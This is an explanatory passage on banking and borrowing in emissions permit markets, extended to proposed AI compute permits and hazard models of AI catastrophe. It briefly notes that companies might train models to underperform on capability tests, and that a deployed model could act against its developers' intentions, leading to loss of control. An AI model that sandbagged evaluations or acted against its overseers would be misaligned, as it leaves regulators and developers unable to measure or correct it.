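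For the main carbon dioxide figures, Heutel assumes a flat marginal damage curve and cost shocks with a standard deviation of $13 a ton. A fixed price is then worth $528 million a year more than a fixed quota, and making the price bankable adds $44 million to $88 million. By the same formulas, bankable permits are worth $440 million to $484 million a year more than a fixed quota, which is more than four-fifths of the fixed price's gain. The flat curve leaves out the link between technology and damage that Karp and Traeger describe, so the comparison probably overstates the advantage of a price.

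Permits can also imitate a price exactly. Newell, Pizer and Zhang showed how in a 2005 article. As Hasegawa and Salant describe it, the government adjusts the permit interest rate to control how the price changes from one period to the next, and the number of permits in the last period to control its level.

In the example, the government could issue 60 permits, allow one-for-one borrowing, and promise to issue however many permits it takes to bring the second-period price to $40. No one would then pay more than $40 for a permit in the first period, because they could borrow one and replace it later for $40. When θ is +20, firms borrow 20 permits and emit 80 units. The government then issues 80 permits in the second period. Firms return 20 of these and use 60.

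If the government wanted the price to rise from $40 to $50, it would set permit interest at −20%. A firm that saved a $40 permit would then have four-fifths of a $50 permit, worth $40, so it would gain nothing by waiting.

Permits with a last-period adjustment give the same emissions as a tax in every case, including those where a tax is the worst choice. They suit a government that wants a stable price but can pass only a permit law. They don't help a government that chose permits to fix total emissions, because the adjustment requires giving up control of that total.

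### Why firms keep a reserve

In the comparisons so far, firms can borrow permits as freely as they save them. Schennach showed that when borrowing is banned, firms hold some spare permits in case of a shortage, even if they don't expect the cap to fall or costs to rise.

Adding a third period to the example shows how many. Suppose the government issues 60 permits in each of three periods, firms may save permits but not borrow them, and there is still no discounting. Marginal abatement cost is 100 − E in the first and third periods. In the second, a shock raises or lowers it by 20, and firms learn which only when that period begins.

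Suppose firms save nothing in the first period, when the price is $40. If costs then turn out to be low, firms save 10 permits for the third period, and the price is $30. If costs are high, they would like to borrow 10 permits from the third period but can't, and the price rises to $60. These two prices average $45, so anyone who buys a permit for $40 and holds it can expect to make $5.

Firms therefore save permits until the profit from doing so disappears. They save about 2.9, which raises the first-period price to $42.9 and changes the second-period price to $28.6 or $57.1, an average of $42.9. If borrowing were allowed, the second-period price would be $30 or $50, an average of $40, and firms would save no permits.

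Doubling the size of the shock doubles the reserve. A higher interest rate reduces the reserve because holding a permit ties up money, and in this example firms keep no reserve if the rate is above about 11% per period.

Hasegawa and Salant credit Schennach with first noticing that permit markets under uncertainty resemble the markets for stored commodities, such as grain, that economists had already modelled. In both, prices are fairly stable while stocks are plentiful but can rise sharply when stocks run low.

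Fell, MacKenzie and Pizer (2012) simulated a carbon market in which cost shocks arrive over time and firms can save permits freely but borrow only within limits. They compared its benefits to society with those of a tax and of permits that expire. According to Hasegawa and Salant, banking made the permit price less volatile and benefited society more than expiring permits did. It did about as well as a tax in the first 10 to 20 years, when firms were less likely to reach the borrowing limit. Newell and Pizer's finding that a price is worth several times as much as a quota therefore overstates the case against bankable permits, because their quotas did not allow banking.

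Banked permits protect firms only until they run out, so governments often add a price ceiling or floor. Pizer (2002) simulated climate policy without banking and found that the best tax produced five times the gains of the best quota, but that adding a price ceiling improved the quota.

When Fell and Morgenstern (2010) combined a price ceiling and floor with banking and borrowing, expected abatement costs were as low as under a tax, and emissions varied less. In later simulations by Fell and others, a ceiling cost firms less when the government would sell unlimited permits to defend it than when it had only a limited reserve, for the same expected total emissions.

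Both sets of simulations count abatement costs but not damage. For a pollutant with a steep damage curve, like the poison, selling unlimited permits at the ceiling price has the same main weakness as a fixed price, because total emissions rise when cutting them is expensive. A limited reserve costs firms more in a bad year but caps how far emissions can rise.

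## Testing the rule against changing caps and real firms

A firm that saves a permit takes a risk on government policy as well as on its own costs. The saved permit loses value if the government later issues more permits than it promised, and gains value if the government issues fewer. Most of the results so far leave out this risk by assuming that firms know the future caps or predict them correctly. They also assume that firms plan as far ahead as they need to and are too small to move the price.

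### Expected policy in today's price

When firms can save permits, news about a future cap changes today's price at once. Europe's trial phase of 2005–07 lacked this link because firms couldn't carry its permits into the next phase. Governments had issued too many, and by late 2007 a trial-phase permit cost a few cents while a permit for 2008 cost more than €20.

The link can also expose firms that save permits to large losses. In 2005 the EPA adopted a rule that would have made eastern power plants hand in two new sulphur dioxide permits per ton from 2010. This helped push the permit price above $1,500 by the end of the year. A court struck the rule down in 2008, the old permits couldn't be used under its replacement, and by 2012 they were almost worthless.

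Whether linking this year's permit price to next year's helps society depends on what firms expect the government to do. Pizer and Prest showed in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating* (2019) that bankable permits can reach the best outcome when firms foresee how the regulator will correct its policy. They concluded that when regulators update their policies, the choice between prices and quantities depends on firms' information and expectations rather than on the relative slopes of the cost and damage curves. A fixed price can't reach the best outcome, because nothing connects this year's price to next year's. But prices work better than permits if governments set later policy inefficiently or firms predict it badly.

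The two-period example from the last section, without discounting, shows how large firms' errors about the future price must be before a fixed price does better than bankable permits. Harm is a flow with a damage slope of two-thirds, and costs turn out $20 higher in both periods, so the best price is $48. A regulator that fixed the price at $40 before knowing this has set it $8 too low, which costs society about $53 in the first period. With bankable permits, the first-period price equals the price firms expect in the second. If they expect $48, society loses nothing. If they expect an election to bring in a stricter government and a price of $58, the first-period price is also $58. Firms then emit 62 units instead of the best 72, and the loss is about $83. Bankable permits beat the fixed price here only if firms expect a price within $8 of the best one.

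Firms must also be able to move permits in the right direction between periods. When costs are high, they need to borrow 12 permits from the second period to emit 72 units. If the law bans borrowing and they have no saved permits, they emit 60 and the loss is $120.

### The temptation to revise a cap

Governments sometimes have good reasons to break a promise about permits. Hasegawa and Salant describe a 1995 model by Gary Biglaiser and others in which firms can invest in equipment that makes pollution cheaper to cut. The best number of permits depends on how much of this equipment firms have. A regulator that can't bind itself will want to change the number it planned after firms invest, but it would have no reason to change the best tax.

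For example, suppose each unit of emissions does $40 of harm, permits cost $40, and a firm with a marginal abatement cost of 100 − E holds 60 permits. New equipment would lower its marginal cost to 80 − E, and it would then emit 40 units. It would still spend $800 on abatement, but it could sell 20 permits for $800. If the regulator sees the equipment and takes those 20 permits back, the firm gains nothing by investing. Under a $40 tax, the firm would keep the $800 it saves in tax, because each unit still does $40 of harm and the regulator has no reason to change the tax.

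Banking, which the model leaves out, would probably strengthen the temptation. A large bank can look like proof that the cap was too loose, even when firms are only preparing for a lower cap. If firms fear that the government will cancel saved permits, they will save fewer.

Political pressure more often pushes towards a looser cap. The EU plans to start a second carbon market, covering buildings and road transport, in 2028. France, the Czech Republic and other governments warned that higher fuel bills could turn people against climate policy, according to a report carried by Euronext. In October 2026, ministers approved changes that make extra permits easier to release. The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch* (2026) reports that the EU will release 40 million permits instead of 20 million if the price passes €45 a tonne in 2020 euros.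 The EU will also start releasing small amounts when the number of permits in circulation falls below 260 million. The earlier plan was to release 100 million at once when the number fell below 210 million.

### Why permit debts are risky

Firms that have saved permits lose money when the government loosens the cap, so they have a reason to defend it. Firms that have borrowed permits have a reason to favor a looser cap, because it makes their debts cheaper to repay.

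With flow harm, the borrowers have a good argument for having their debt forgiven. In the earlier example with periods about 28 years apart, firms emit 84 units in the first period and so owe 24 of the 60 permits issued for the second, when they can emit only 36 units. Avoiding the last unit in the second period costs $64 and prevents only $24 of harm. The first period's pollution has gone by then, so the best level for the second is still 60, and a regulator that looked only at costs and harm from then on would forgive the whole debt.

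Firms can anticipate this. If they expect the government to forgive half of what they borrow, they borrow 33 permits instead of 24, and total emissions rise from 120 to about 136. If they expect it to forgive everything, they can borrow without limit at no cost, and the first-period cap has no effect.

When harm is cumulative, the case for forgiving permit debts is much weaker. If 120 was the right total, every unit beyond that does more harm than it saves in costs. But the firms still owe the permits, and a government may prefer a higher total to factory closures.

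The Kyoto Protocol required countries that exceeded their limits to make up the excess plus an extra 30%, but a country could avoid this by leaving the treaty. Canada's emissions were well above its limit for 2008–12. In December 2011 it announced that it would leave, and its withdrawal took effect before it had to make up any of the excess.

Bankruptcy is another risk when firms borrow permits. A firm that borrows has only promised to cut its emissions later, and if it fails first, the regulator may never collect the permits it owes. Firms that expect to fail also have the most reason to borrow. A firm that saves permits has already cut its emissions, so it leaves spare permits behind if it fails.

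These risks are one reason governments restrict borrowing more than banking. Of the nine programmes in the table that Hasegawa and Salant reproduce, eight explicitly allow banking in some form. Only the Waxman-Markey bill explicitly allowed borrowing. Some other programmes let firms borrow in practice, but only for one to three years, which leaves little time for a large debt to build up.

### The European Market Stability Reserve

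The main European market adjusts supply by a formula fixed in advance, which is meant to make the changes predictable. After 2008, a recession and an inflow of credits from projects abroad left firms with a large bank of permits, and from 2012 the price was below €10 a tonne. Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl (2021) explain in *An endogenous emissions cap produces a green paradox* that the EU responded in 2015 by creating the Market Stability Reserve, which would hold permits back from auction while the bank was large and return them later. This didn't raise the price, because the total number of permits stayed the same. In 2018 the EU therefore decided to cancel permits in the reserve above a certain limit.

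Under the law as amended in 2023, the rules depend on the number of permits in circulation, which is roughly the size of the bank.

| Permits in circulation | Effect on the next year's auctions |
|---|---|
| More than 1,096 million | The reserve takes in 24% of the number in circulation |
| 833 million to 1,096 million | The reserve takes in the excess over 833 million |
| 400 million to 833 million | No change |
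| Fewer than 400 million | The reserve releases 100 million |

If firms hold 1.2 billion permits, for example, the EU auctions 288 million fewer over the following year. Firms keep all their saved permits, because the reserve takes only new ones.

The reserve's own holdings have a separate limit. Since the 2023 amendment, any permits it holds above 400 million become invalid. The EU has cancelled more than 3 billion permits since 2023, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026). In their 2019 talk *Endogenous Emission Caps Always Induce a Green Paradox*, Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl expected that cancellations would probably exceed one year's emissions. Three billion tonnes was about two years' emissions at the time.

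In October 2026, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed to raise the limit from 400 million to 700 million. Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, according to Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*. The new limit takes effect on the third day after official publication. The stated aim is to have more permits available if supply runs short in the late 2030s and early 2040s. At 100 million a year, a full reserve could top up the auctions for seven years instead of four. Emissions could be up to 300 million tonnes higher as a result, if firms eventually use all the permits that would otherwise have been cancelled.

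### How an expected fall in demand can raise emissions

Under a fixed cap, closing a coal plant doesn't change total emissions, because other firms use the permits it no longer needs. Economists call this the waterbed effect. The 2018 reform weakened it. Gerlagh and colleagues cite an estimate by Grischa Perino that reducing permit demand by one tonne in 2018 would lower total emissions by 0.4 to 0.8 tonnes. The unused permits would enlarge the bank, so the reserve would take in more permits and the EU would eventually cancel more.

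But Gerlagh and colleagues found that a fall in demand can also raise total emissions, if firms expect it years in advance. In their two-period model,

total emissions = permits issued − δ × bank,

where δ is the share of the bank that the government subtracts from later supply. Anything that makes firms save less therefore raises the total.

In the two-period example with a discount factor of 1.25, suppose the government plans to issue 80 permits and then 40. It withholds one of the 40 for every two that firms save, so δ is one-half. Firms save 20 permits, the government cancels 10, and prices are $40 and $50. Total emissions are 110 instead of 120. Each firm can still exchange a saved permit for one later permit, so the price still rises at the rate of interest, but for firms as a group, every two permits saved add only one to later supply.

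Now suppose that another policy, such as closing coal plants, lowers uncontrolled emissions by 14 units.

| When demand falls by 14 | Permits saved | Permits cancelled | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 20 | 10 | 110 |
| First period | 30 | 15 | 105 |
| Both periods, as firms expect | 22 | 11 | 109 |
| Second period, as firms expect | 12 | 6 | 114 |
| Second period, as a surprise | 20 | 10 | 110 |

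If firms expect the plants to close in the second period, they also expect permits to be less scarce then, so they save fewer of them. Second-period emissions fall from 50 to 46, but first-period emissions rise from 60 to 68, so the policy raises total emissions by 4 units.

Gerlagh and colleagues call this a green paradox, a term economists also use for the risk that owners of oil and coal will sell faster if they expect strict climate policy later. Unlike that older paradox, which changes when emissions happen, this one also increases total emissions. In simulations of the European market, they found that the effect may be substantial, especially when firms know about a fall in demand several years ahead. They were worried about the European Green Deal of 2019, which announced deep cuts decades ahead.

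Their simplest remedy is to issue fewer permits whenever another policy will reduce demand for them. If the government in the example also cuts second-period permits by 14, firms save 20 as before, and total emissions fall by the full 14 units, to 96. The EU did something like this in 2023, when it roughly doubled the rate at which the cap falls each year.

The other remedy is to reduce supply when the permit price falls. In the example, the first-period price falls from $40 to $36 if demand drops in the first period, and to $32 if firms expect it to drop in the second. In both cases, the lower price correctly indicates that permits have become less scarce. The size of the bank is an unreliable indicator because it grows in one case and shrinks in the other. Gerlagh and colleagues think the EU left prices out of the formula because regulating them is politically sensitive.

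A reserve with a sharp threshold can also make the market unpredictable. Suppose the government withholds permits only if firms save more than 18. If firms expect it to withhold none, they save 15.6, and it withholds none. If they expect cuts, later permits look scarcer, so they save 20, which triggers the cuts. Gerlagh and colleagues found that the European market could have more than one equilibrium too. Until 2023, the European reserve removed about 200 million permits from auction if the bank was just over 833 million, but none if it was just under. The band between 833 million and 1,096 million now smooths out that jump.

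### Whether firms save as much as predicted

Ellerman and Montero compared the bank in the American sulphur dioxide market from 1995 to 2001 with the bank that would have minimised costs. By the end of 1999, firms had saved 11.65 million of the 38.1 million permits issued. Forecasts had ranged from 2 million to 15 million. Monthly returns on permits showed no significant correlation with the stock market, so Ellerman and Montero judged that firms should discount them at a risk-free rate. With a real rate of 4% and uncontrolled emissions growing by 0.65% a year, the simulated bank closely followed the real one through 1999. Firms used 2.8 million saved permits in the next two years, which fits growth of 1% to 1.25% and discount rates between 3.1% and 3.8%. Many observers, including Ellerman and Montero, had thought the bank too large, partly because they had assumed the higher discount rates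 that suit investments in power stations. The test is good evidence that firms as a whole saved about the right amount, but weaker evidence of how they decided, because several combinations of growth and discount rate fit the same bank.

Evidence from the European market suggests that firms plan over shorter periods. Simon Quemin and Raphaël Trotignon (2021), in *Emissions Trading with Rolling Horizons*, modelled firms that plan a limited number of years ahead and move this window forward each year. They fitted the model to yearly permit prices and banked permits from 2008 to 2017. It reproduced the bank using the discount rates implied by permit futures, and it matched prices better than a model in which firms plan over an infinite horizon.

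Firms that look only a few years ahead can make much smaller early cuts. In the earlier example where the cap falls from 80 to 40 after five years, firms with unlimited foresight start with a price of $31.7 and emissions of 68 units a year. If they look only six years ahead, they at first consider five years of the higher cap and one of the lower. The price then starts at $22.9 and emissions at 77. As their horizon takes in more years of the lower cap, the price rises, at first by about 23% a year, although the interest rate is 5%. When the cap falls, they have saved 67 permits, compared with 80 under unlimited foresight.

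Anyone who looked further ahead could make a large profit by buying permits in the first year, and enough such buyers would remove the effect. A short-horizon model therefore holds only if far-sighted investors are scarce or cautious. That seems plausible in a market where the government keeps changing the rules, since a distant cap may never come into force.

If firms do plan this way, announcing a strict cap that takes effect in 15 years will do little to reduce emissions now, and a government that wants early cuts has to lower near-term caps. Short horizons would also weaken the green paradox, because firms would ignore a coal phase-out until it came within their planning horizon.

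### A large permit holder

One firm that holds many permits can distort prices even if all other firms plan perfectly. Suppose the government issues 40 permits in each period to many small firms, whose combined marginal abatement cost is 100 − E. In the first period, it also gives 40 extra permits to one large firm that has no emissions. Firms may save permits but not borrow them.

In a competitive market, 24.4 of the extra permits would sell in the first period at $35.6 each, and 15.6 would sell in the second at $44.4. But every extra permit the large holder sells lowers the price of all the others it sells in that period. Since it sells more in the first period, it gains by holding some of those permits back for the second. Its best plan is to sell 21.1 permits at $38.9 and then 18.9 at $41.1.

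The permit price now rises by only 6% between periods, while money earns 25%. Small firms would therefore like to borrow permits, which would restore the competitive prices, but the law forbids it. A ban on borrowing can thus protect a large holder's market power.

The effect of this distortion depends on the pollutant. With cumulative harm, it raises discounted abatement costs by $10, or less than 1%. With the flow harm from the earlier section, society is better off than under competition, because emissions of 61.1 and 58.9 are closer to the best path of 60 and 60. The total of abatement costs and damage falls from $3,630 to $3,602.

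*A Note on Market Power in an Emission Permits Market with Banking* (Liski and Montero, 2003) studies a market like the American one, where the government issues fewer permits after some years. If one large firm receives all the extra early permits, the price starts above the competitive level and rises more slowly than the interest rate, and the bank takes longer to run out than under competition.

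They also found that a large firm can distort prices when the small firms receive all the extra permits, provided it will have market power after banking ends. If it expects to be a net seller by then, it builds its own bank and keeps it until the small firms have used theirs. The price rises at the interest rate while the small firms still have saved permits, then rises more slowly and settles above the competitive level. If the large firm expects to be a net buyer, the price settles below that level.

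Like a government, the large firm has trouble making believable promises. It would like to announce a slowly rising price, so that small firms sell their saved permits early, and then raise the price once those firms have none left. The small firms expect this, so they hold on to their permits.

Liski and Montero describe the direction of these effects without estimating their size. Montero has shown elsewhere that market power would make the actual bank differ noticeably from the efficient one, so the American results suggest that no firm had much power in that market. Most theory still leaves out market power. Bonesini and Lanaro (2026), in *Mean-Field Model for Pollution Abatement via Cap and Trade Mechanism*, let the regulator adjust supply in real time, but they too assume that no firm can move the price. That assumption is reasonable for a market with thousands of power stations and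 factories. If a handful of firms did most of the capped activity, the regulator would probably need to limit how many permits each could hold.

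## What a permit for AI development would count

A handful of companies train the most advanced AI models, and several recent proposals would limit them with permits like those for carbon. Most of these proposals count compute, the computation used to train, run or research AI systems, because companies already meter it. The compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

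### Permits for training, running and building

Joel Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026), proposes permits for training. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, cap their total compute in a given period, and let developers trade permits measured in units of compute. Independent evaluations of each developer's safeguards would set a risk multiplier. With a multiplier of 0.8, a developer would hand in 80 permits for 100 units of compute, and with 1.2 it would hand in 120. The number of permits would therefore limit compute weighted by risk, much as the San Francisco ratios weighted pollution by distance.

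Christoph doesn't specify how long the period would be, or whether developers could save or borrow permits. If they could save them, the amount of training a saved permit covers could change, because the developer's multiplier can change before the permit is used. A developer whose multiplier falls from 1 to 0.8 can train 25% more with each saved permit, which is equivalent to 25% interest. That is reasonable if better safeguards have really cut the risk by a fifth, but it is a loophole if the developer has only become better at passing evaluations.

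Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, would limit the running of models for customers and leave training alone, since they think a cap on all AI computation would harm research. They mainly want to reduce emissions and help smaller companies compete. Each year, large AI companies would receive free allowances of electrical power. A company's allocation would be

A = O × B × C,

where O is the amount of computation it does, B is a benchmark for the power needed per unit of computation, and C is an adjustment that the regulator can make for each company. If O is 100 and both B and C are 1, the company gets 100 allowances. If it needs only 0.8 units of power per unit of computation, it can do the same work with 80 and sell or save the other 20, or use them all and do 125 units of computation. Since O follows the company's own computation, a company that grows gets more allowances,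 so total power use isn't fixed in the way that European emissions are.

Companies could save spare allowances for future years. Bornstein and Bedi don't mention borrowing, and they would heavily penalise any company that used more than it held.

Their mathematical model covers a single year and leaves saving out. A company doing x units of computation suffers a loss of 1/xᵏ from the imperfections of its model and pays a cost of a per unit, so it chooses

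x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

An allowance price of b per unit raises the unit cost from a to a + b. With k = 1, a = 0.01 and b = 0.03, computation falls from 10 units to 5. Any positive price reduces computation in the model, but the model takes that price as given. It doesn't show how many allowances a government would have to issue to produce the price, or how the price would change if companies saved allowances.

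The unit also needs a clearer definition before anyone can save it. Bornstein and Bedi give one-megawatt allowances as an example, and a megawatt is a rate of energy use. A saved allowance might let a company draw one extra megawatt throughout the following year, which would limit how much computation it could concentrate in a short period. Or the allowance might cover the same energy, 8,760 megawatt-hours, at any speed. The company could then draw twelve extra megawatts for a month, so the allowance would not limit that concentration.

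The third proposal comes from *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario that AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives only in 2040. The participating countries cap the production of robots and compute and issue tradable permits. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and the computing power of 5 billion H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. A permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

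The cap in the scenario lets production grow fourfold a year, but Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, describe a limit of one doubling a year through "compute cap-and-trade". The doubling may refer to the economy, since they mention it alongside GDP growth of about 85%. Over five years, fourfold annual growth multiplies the starting amount by 1,024, while annual doubling multiplies it by 32.

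Summaries of the plan do not specify whether companies could save or borrow permits. Borrowing would matter more than saving, because a fast-growing cap makes permits scarce now and plentiful later. If the cap allows 100 chips this year and 400 next year, borrowing a quarter of next year's permits would double this year's production.

Chips also differ from emissions in that they last. Suppose a company borrows permits for 100 chips, builds them a year early, and then builds 100 fewer the next year. It ends up with the same number of chips, but 100 of them have run for an extra year. If the harm depends on total computation, borrowing chip permits one for one therefore increases the harm.

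The regulator would also have to decide which chips count. The plan mostly leaves consumer hardware alone. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the planners suggest that governments might need to put consumer hardware under cap-and-trade too, or require designs that can't train AI, if production were heading for about twice current levels.

### Limits that companies can't trade

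Other proposals set limits without a market. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* (2025), Anthony Aguirre proposes two adjustable ceilings. The computation behind any AI model's output could not exceed 10²⁷ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the system could not run faster than 10²⁰ of them a second. At that speed, a system would perform 10²⁷ operations in about 116 days.

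The ceiling on the total lets a developer spread its use for one model over any period, whether four months or four years, but the ceiling on the rate doesn't let it run faster one day to make up for being idle the day before. Both ceilings apply to each model separately, so a developer that uses less on one model can't add the difference to another, though the ceilings don't limit how many models it trains.

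The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft international agreement in 2025. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's total, and monitor runs above 10²². These thresholds also apply to single runs, so a developer that stays below them has no unused allowance to save or sell.

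AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) proposes regulating how companies divide their compute. In one version, a company must use at least 70% to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for making its models more capable. These percentages are examples, and the safety minimum might start at 5% and rise to 25% later. The government would adjust both minimums as it measured how fast capabilities were growing.

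Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose directly capping the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by a year. In the full plan, each company counts its processor-hours, converts them to a common unit such as H100 hours, and publishes an audited breakdown, perhaps every two weeks. If the cap applied to each two-week average, a company could use 30% of its compute for capabilities research in one week and none in the next. Firms in carbon markets have the same freedom between settlement dates, but over much longer periods.

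A share of compute can't be banked, and capping it doesn't cap the amount of compute used for capabilities. The full plan includes an illustrative company that devotes 66% of its compute to capabilities. If the company had to cut this share to 15% while its total compute grew fourfold a year, its compute for capabilities would return to the original amount in a little over a year.

A rule against saving permits wouldn't stop companies from storing what their compute produces. AI Futures Project warns that, during a pause in training, they might generate training data early and use it later.

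### Why a saved unit of compute does more later

For a pollutant, the permit and the damage function use the same unit. One tonne of carbon dioxide adds one tonne to the stock, no matter which firm emits it or what technology the firm uses. An operation on a chip does no comparable harm. Christoph writes that "Compute is not harm", and Aguirre describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk.

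The relation between compute and capability changes every year, because researchers find algorithms that do the same work with fewer operations. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 a year, and warns that if the most capable systems improved as fast, a compute limit would soon stop being useful. The rate for today's models may be different, but 2.5 illustrates the effect on the exchange rate.

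Suppose a company has permits for 100 units of training compute in each of two years, and algorithms are 2.5 times as efficient in the second year. The second year's 100 units can then achieve as much as 250 units in the first, so the permits are equivalent to 350 first-year units in total. This measure, compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, is often called effective compute.

| Choice | First year | Second year | Total compute | Total effective compute |
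|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange | 100 | 100 | 200 | 350 |
| Save 20 permits | 80 | 120 | 200 | 380 |
| Borrow 20 permits | 120 | 80 | 200 | 320 |

When companies save or borrow permits one for one, total compute stays constant, but saving raises total effective compute and borrowing lowers it. Companies that want the most capability from their permits therefore have a reason to wait, although those racing a rival may still prefer to use theirs first.

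To keep effective compute constant, the regulator would have to shrink saved permits as algorithms improve. If efficiency grows by a factor of e in a year, and q is the permit interest rate that would be right for effective compute, then the right rate for ordinary compute satisfies

(1 + r) × e = 1 + q.

If one-for-one exchange is right for effective compute, q is zero, and with e = 2.5 the rate for ordinary compute, r, is −60%. A company that saves 100 permits should then have 40 a year later, and one that borrows 100 should repay 40. If q is 25%, r is −50%. These corrections are far larger than any that carbon dioxide needs, and they depend on efficiency growth, which regulators would have to forecast. With q at zero, r would be −33% if efficiency grew by 50% in a year and −75% if it quadrupled.

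Companies use compute for experiments that find better algorithms, but the formula treats these improvements as arriving on their own. Suppose the company borrows 20 permits and uses them for experiments, so that it trains with 100 units in the first year and 80 in the second. If the experiments raise second-year efficiency by more than 25%, from 2.5 to above 3.125, total effective compute in training exceeds the 350 it would have reached without borrowing. The right exchange rate therefore depends on what a company does with its compute. If it publishes a better algorithm, every competitor also gets more effective compute from its permits.

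Effective compute isn't the same as capability either. Ten separate training runs don't produce the same model as one run ten times the size, so it matters whether companies can pool their permits. If Christoph's total cap allowed saving, a company that received permits for 10 units a year could save them for two years and train one model with 30 units in the third. A ceiling on each model, like Aguirre's, would limit this even if companies could save permits.

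A permit scheme that starts in 2027 would count none of the compute used to train models finished in 2026. Those models don't decay, and their owners can copy them, improve them with a little more training, or use them to produce data for the next model. Two companies with the same number of permits could therefore reach very different levels of capability, and a permit would be worth more to the company that started with the better model.

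The gap between the unit and capability differs from proposal to proposal.

| Unit | Proposal | How capability can grow without more units |
|---|---|---|
| Power for running models | Bornstein and Bedi | More efficient chips, better algorithms, unlimited training |
| Chips | *AI 2040* | Better algorithms, moving chips from customers to research |
| Operations in high-stakes training | Christoph | Better algorithms, splitting work into runs too small to count, more computation per answer |
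| Operations per model | Aguirre | Better algorithms, more models |
| Share of a company's compute | AI Futures Project | Growth in total compute, better algorithms, data made in advance |

Better algorithms appear in every row, so some proposals limit them separately. MIRI's draft would restrict research into more efficient training. In *AI 2040*, governments try to slow such research so that most progress comes from adding compute, which would make compute a better measure of capability. In the mid-2030s, when AI outperforms top human experts, the governments also stop raising capability, regardless of how many chip permits are available.

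### Counting capability or risk instead

A regulator could avoid the conversion by limiting capability itself. AI Futures Project suggests measuring it with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for a model's general ability, and using the results to adjust the compute shares. Companies might train their models to do badly on the tests, though AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this.

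Such scores pose a more basic problem for a permit market, because they can't be added together. Two models that each score 100 aren't equivalent to one that scores 200, and a company can't give up ten points so that another can have them. A company also can't save ten points for next year by staying ten below its limit this year.

Small risks add up, at least approximately. If governments could run it well, AI Futures Project would prefer a system in which independent assessors estimate the existential risk from each company's work and a maximum is set. Its example maximum is an average of about 1% per company per month. With three companies at that level, the combined chance of catastrophe would reach 40% in about 17 months, which AI Futures Project admits is enormously high by the standards of aviation.

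In principle, companies could trade or save an allowance of risk. A company that used only half of its 1% allowance this month could run a risk of 1.5% the next. But nobody can measure risk the way they measure compute, and AI Futures Project expects companies to press the assessors for low estimates. If companies could save or sell unused risk, a low estimate would also be worth money.

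## Deciding whether harm from AI growth depends on speed, level or stored inputs

Suppose a regulator could measure AI capability well enough to issue one permit for each equal increase. An increase would then correspond to an emission, and the capability level to the accumulated stock. This stock barely decays, because the level falls only if companies shut systems down and keep them off.

As with carbon dioxide, whether companies should be able to save or borrow permits depends on when the harm occurs, so knowing that decay is slow isn't enough to decide. The harm here is a hazard, the chance of catastrophe in a given period if none has happened before. By catastrophe, most writers mean that humans permanently lose control of AI.

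### Three views of the danger

If the speed of AI growth is the danger, it is because safety work can't keep up. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the AI they build in the next stage won't destroy humanity. AI systems may do most of the safety work, but the time they have still matters. Legislators and auditors need time too. On this view, two steps in one year are more than twice as dangerous as one, so AI growth resembles a flow pollutant with rising marginal damage.

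If harm depends on the level AI has reached, it is a stock harm, because the hazard lasts as long as a dangerous system exists. A deployed model can act against its developers' intentions on any day it runs, so the longer it is in use, the more chances it has to fail. The hazard can also grow gradually, as in one scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), where humans stay in charge but the chance of extinction rises with consumption.

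The danger may also come from the step itself, when a developer trains a system whose properties nobody yet knows. Each step then carries a one-time risk, so the harm is cumulative and depends on the number of steps, not the time between them.

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks, which last as long as a situation does, from step risks, which come with a change. Toby Ord calls a step risk a "transition risk" in *The Precipice*, as *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes.

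Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, puts both into one formula:

hazard = (h + k × v) × e^(−s),

where h is the monthly hazard from having a model at the current level, k is the hazard per unit of capability gained, v is the speed of progress and s is the stock of safety knowledge. If safety knowledge stays the same, halving the speed of a climb from one level to another doubles the total state hazard, because the climb takes twice as long. The total step hazard stays the same. For speed to be dangerous in itself, k would have to rise with v.

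### Four steps in four years

Suppose companies receive permits for one capability step a year for four years. They can use each permit in its own year, save them all for year four, or borrow the later three and take all four steps in year one. They reach level four in every case. The table gives the chance of catastrophe within the four years.

| What sets the yearly hazard | One step a year | All in year four (banked) | All in year one (borrowed) |
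|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for each step taken | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 1% times the square of the year's steps | 3.9% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| 1% times the level | 9.7% | 4.0% | 15.1% |

In the first row, the world has a 99% chance of surviving each of the four steps, no matter when companies take them. In the second, taking four steps in one year is sixteen times as dangerous as taking one. In the third, steady growth brings yearly hazards of 1%, 2%, 3% and 4%. Saving all the permits until the last year avoids the first three of those hazards, while borrowing them all in the first year makes the hazard 4% in every year.

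Banking therefore quadruples the risk if speed is the danger and more than halves it if the level is. Borrowing never helps here. A regulator unsure which is the danger would do better with even growth than with banking, unless it put the chance that speed is the danger below about one in three. That threshold depends on both hazards starting at 1%.

The result in the third row also depends on where the row stops. From year five, the hazard is 4% a year no matter how companies reached level four. If nothing makes that level safer, the chance of surviving another fifty years is 13%, and banking would only delay the danger.

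### Growing out of danger

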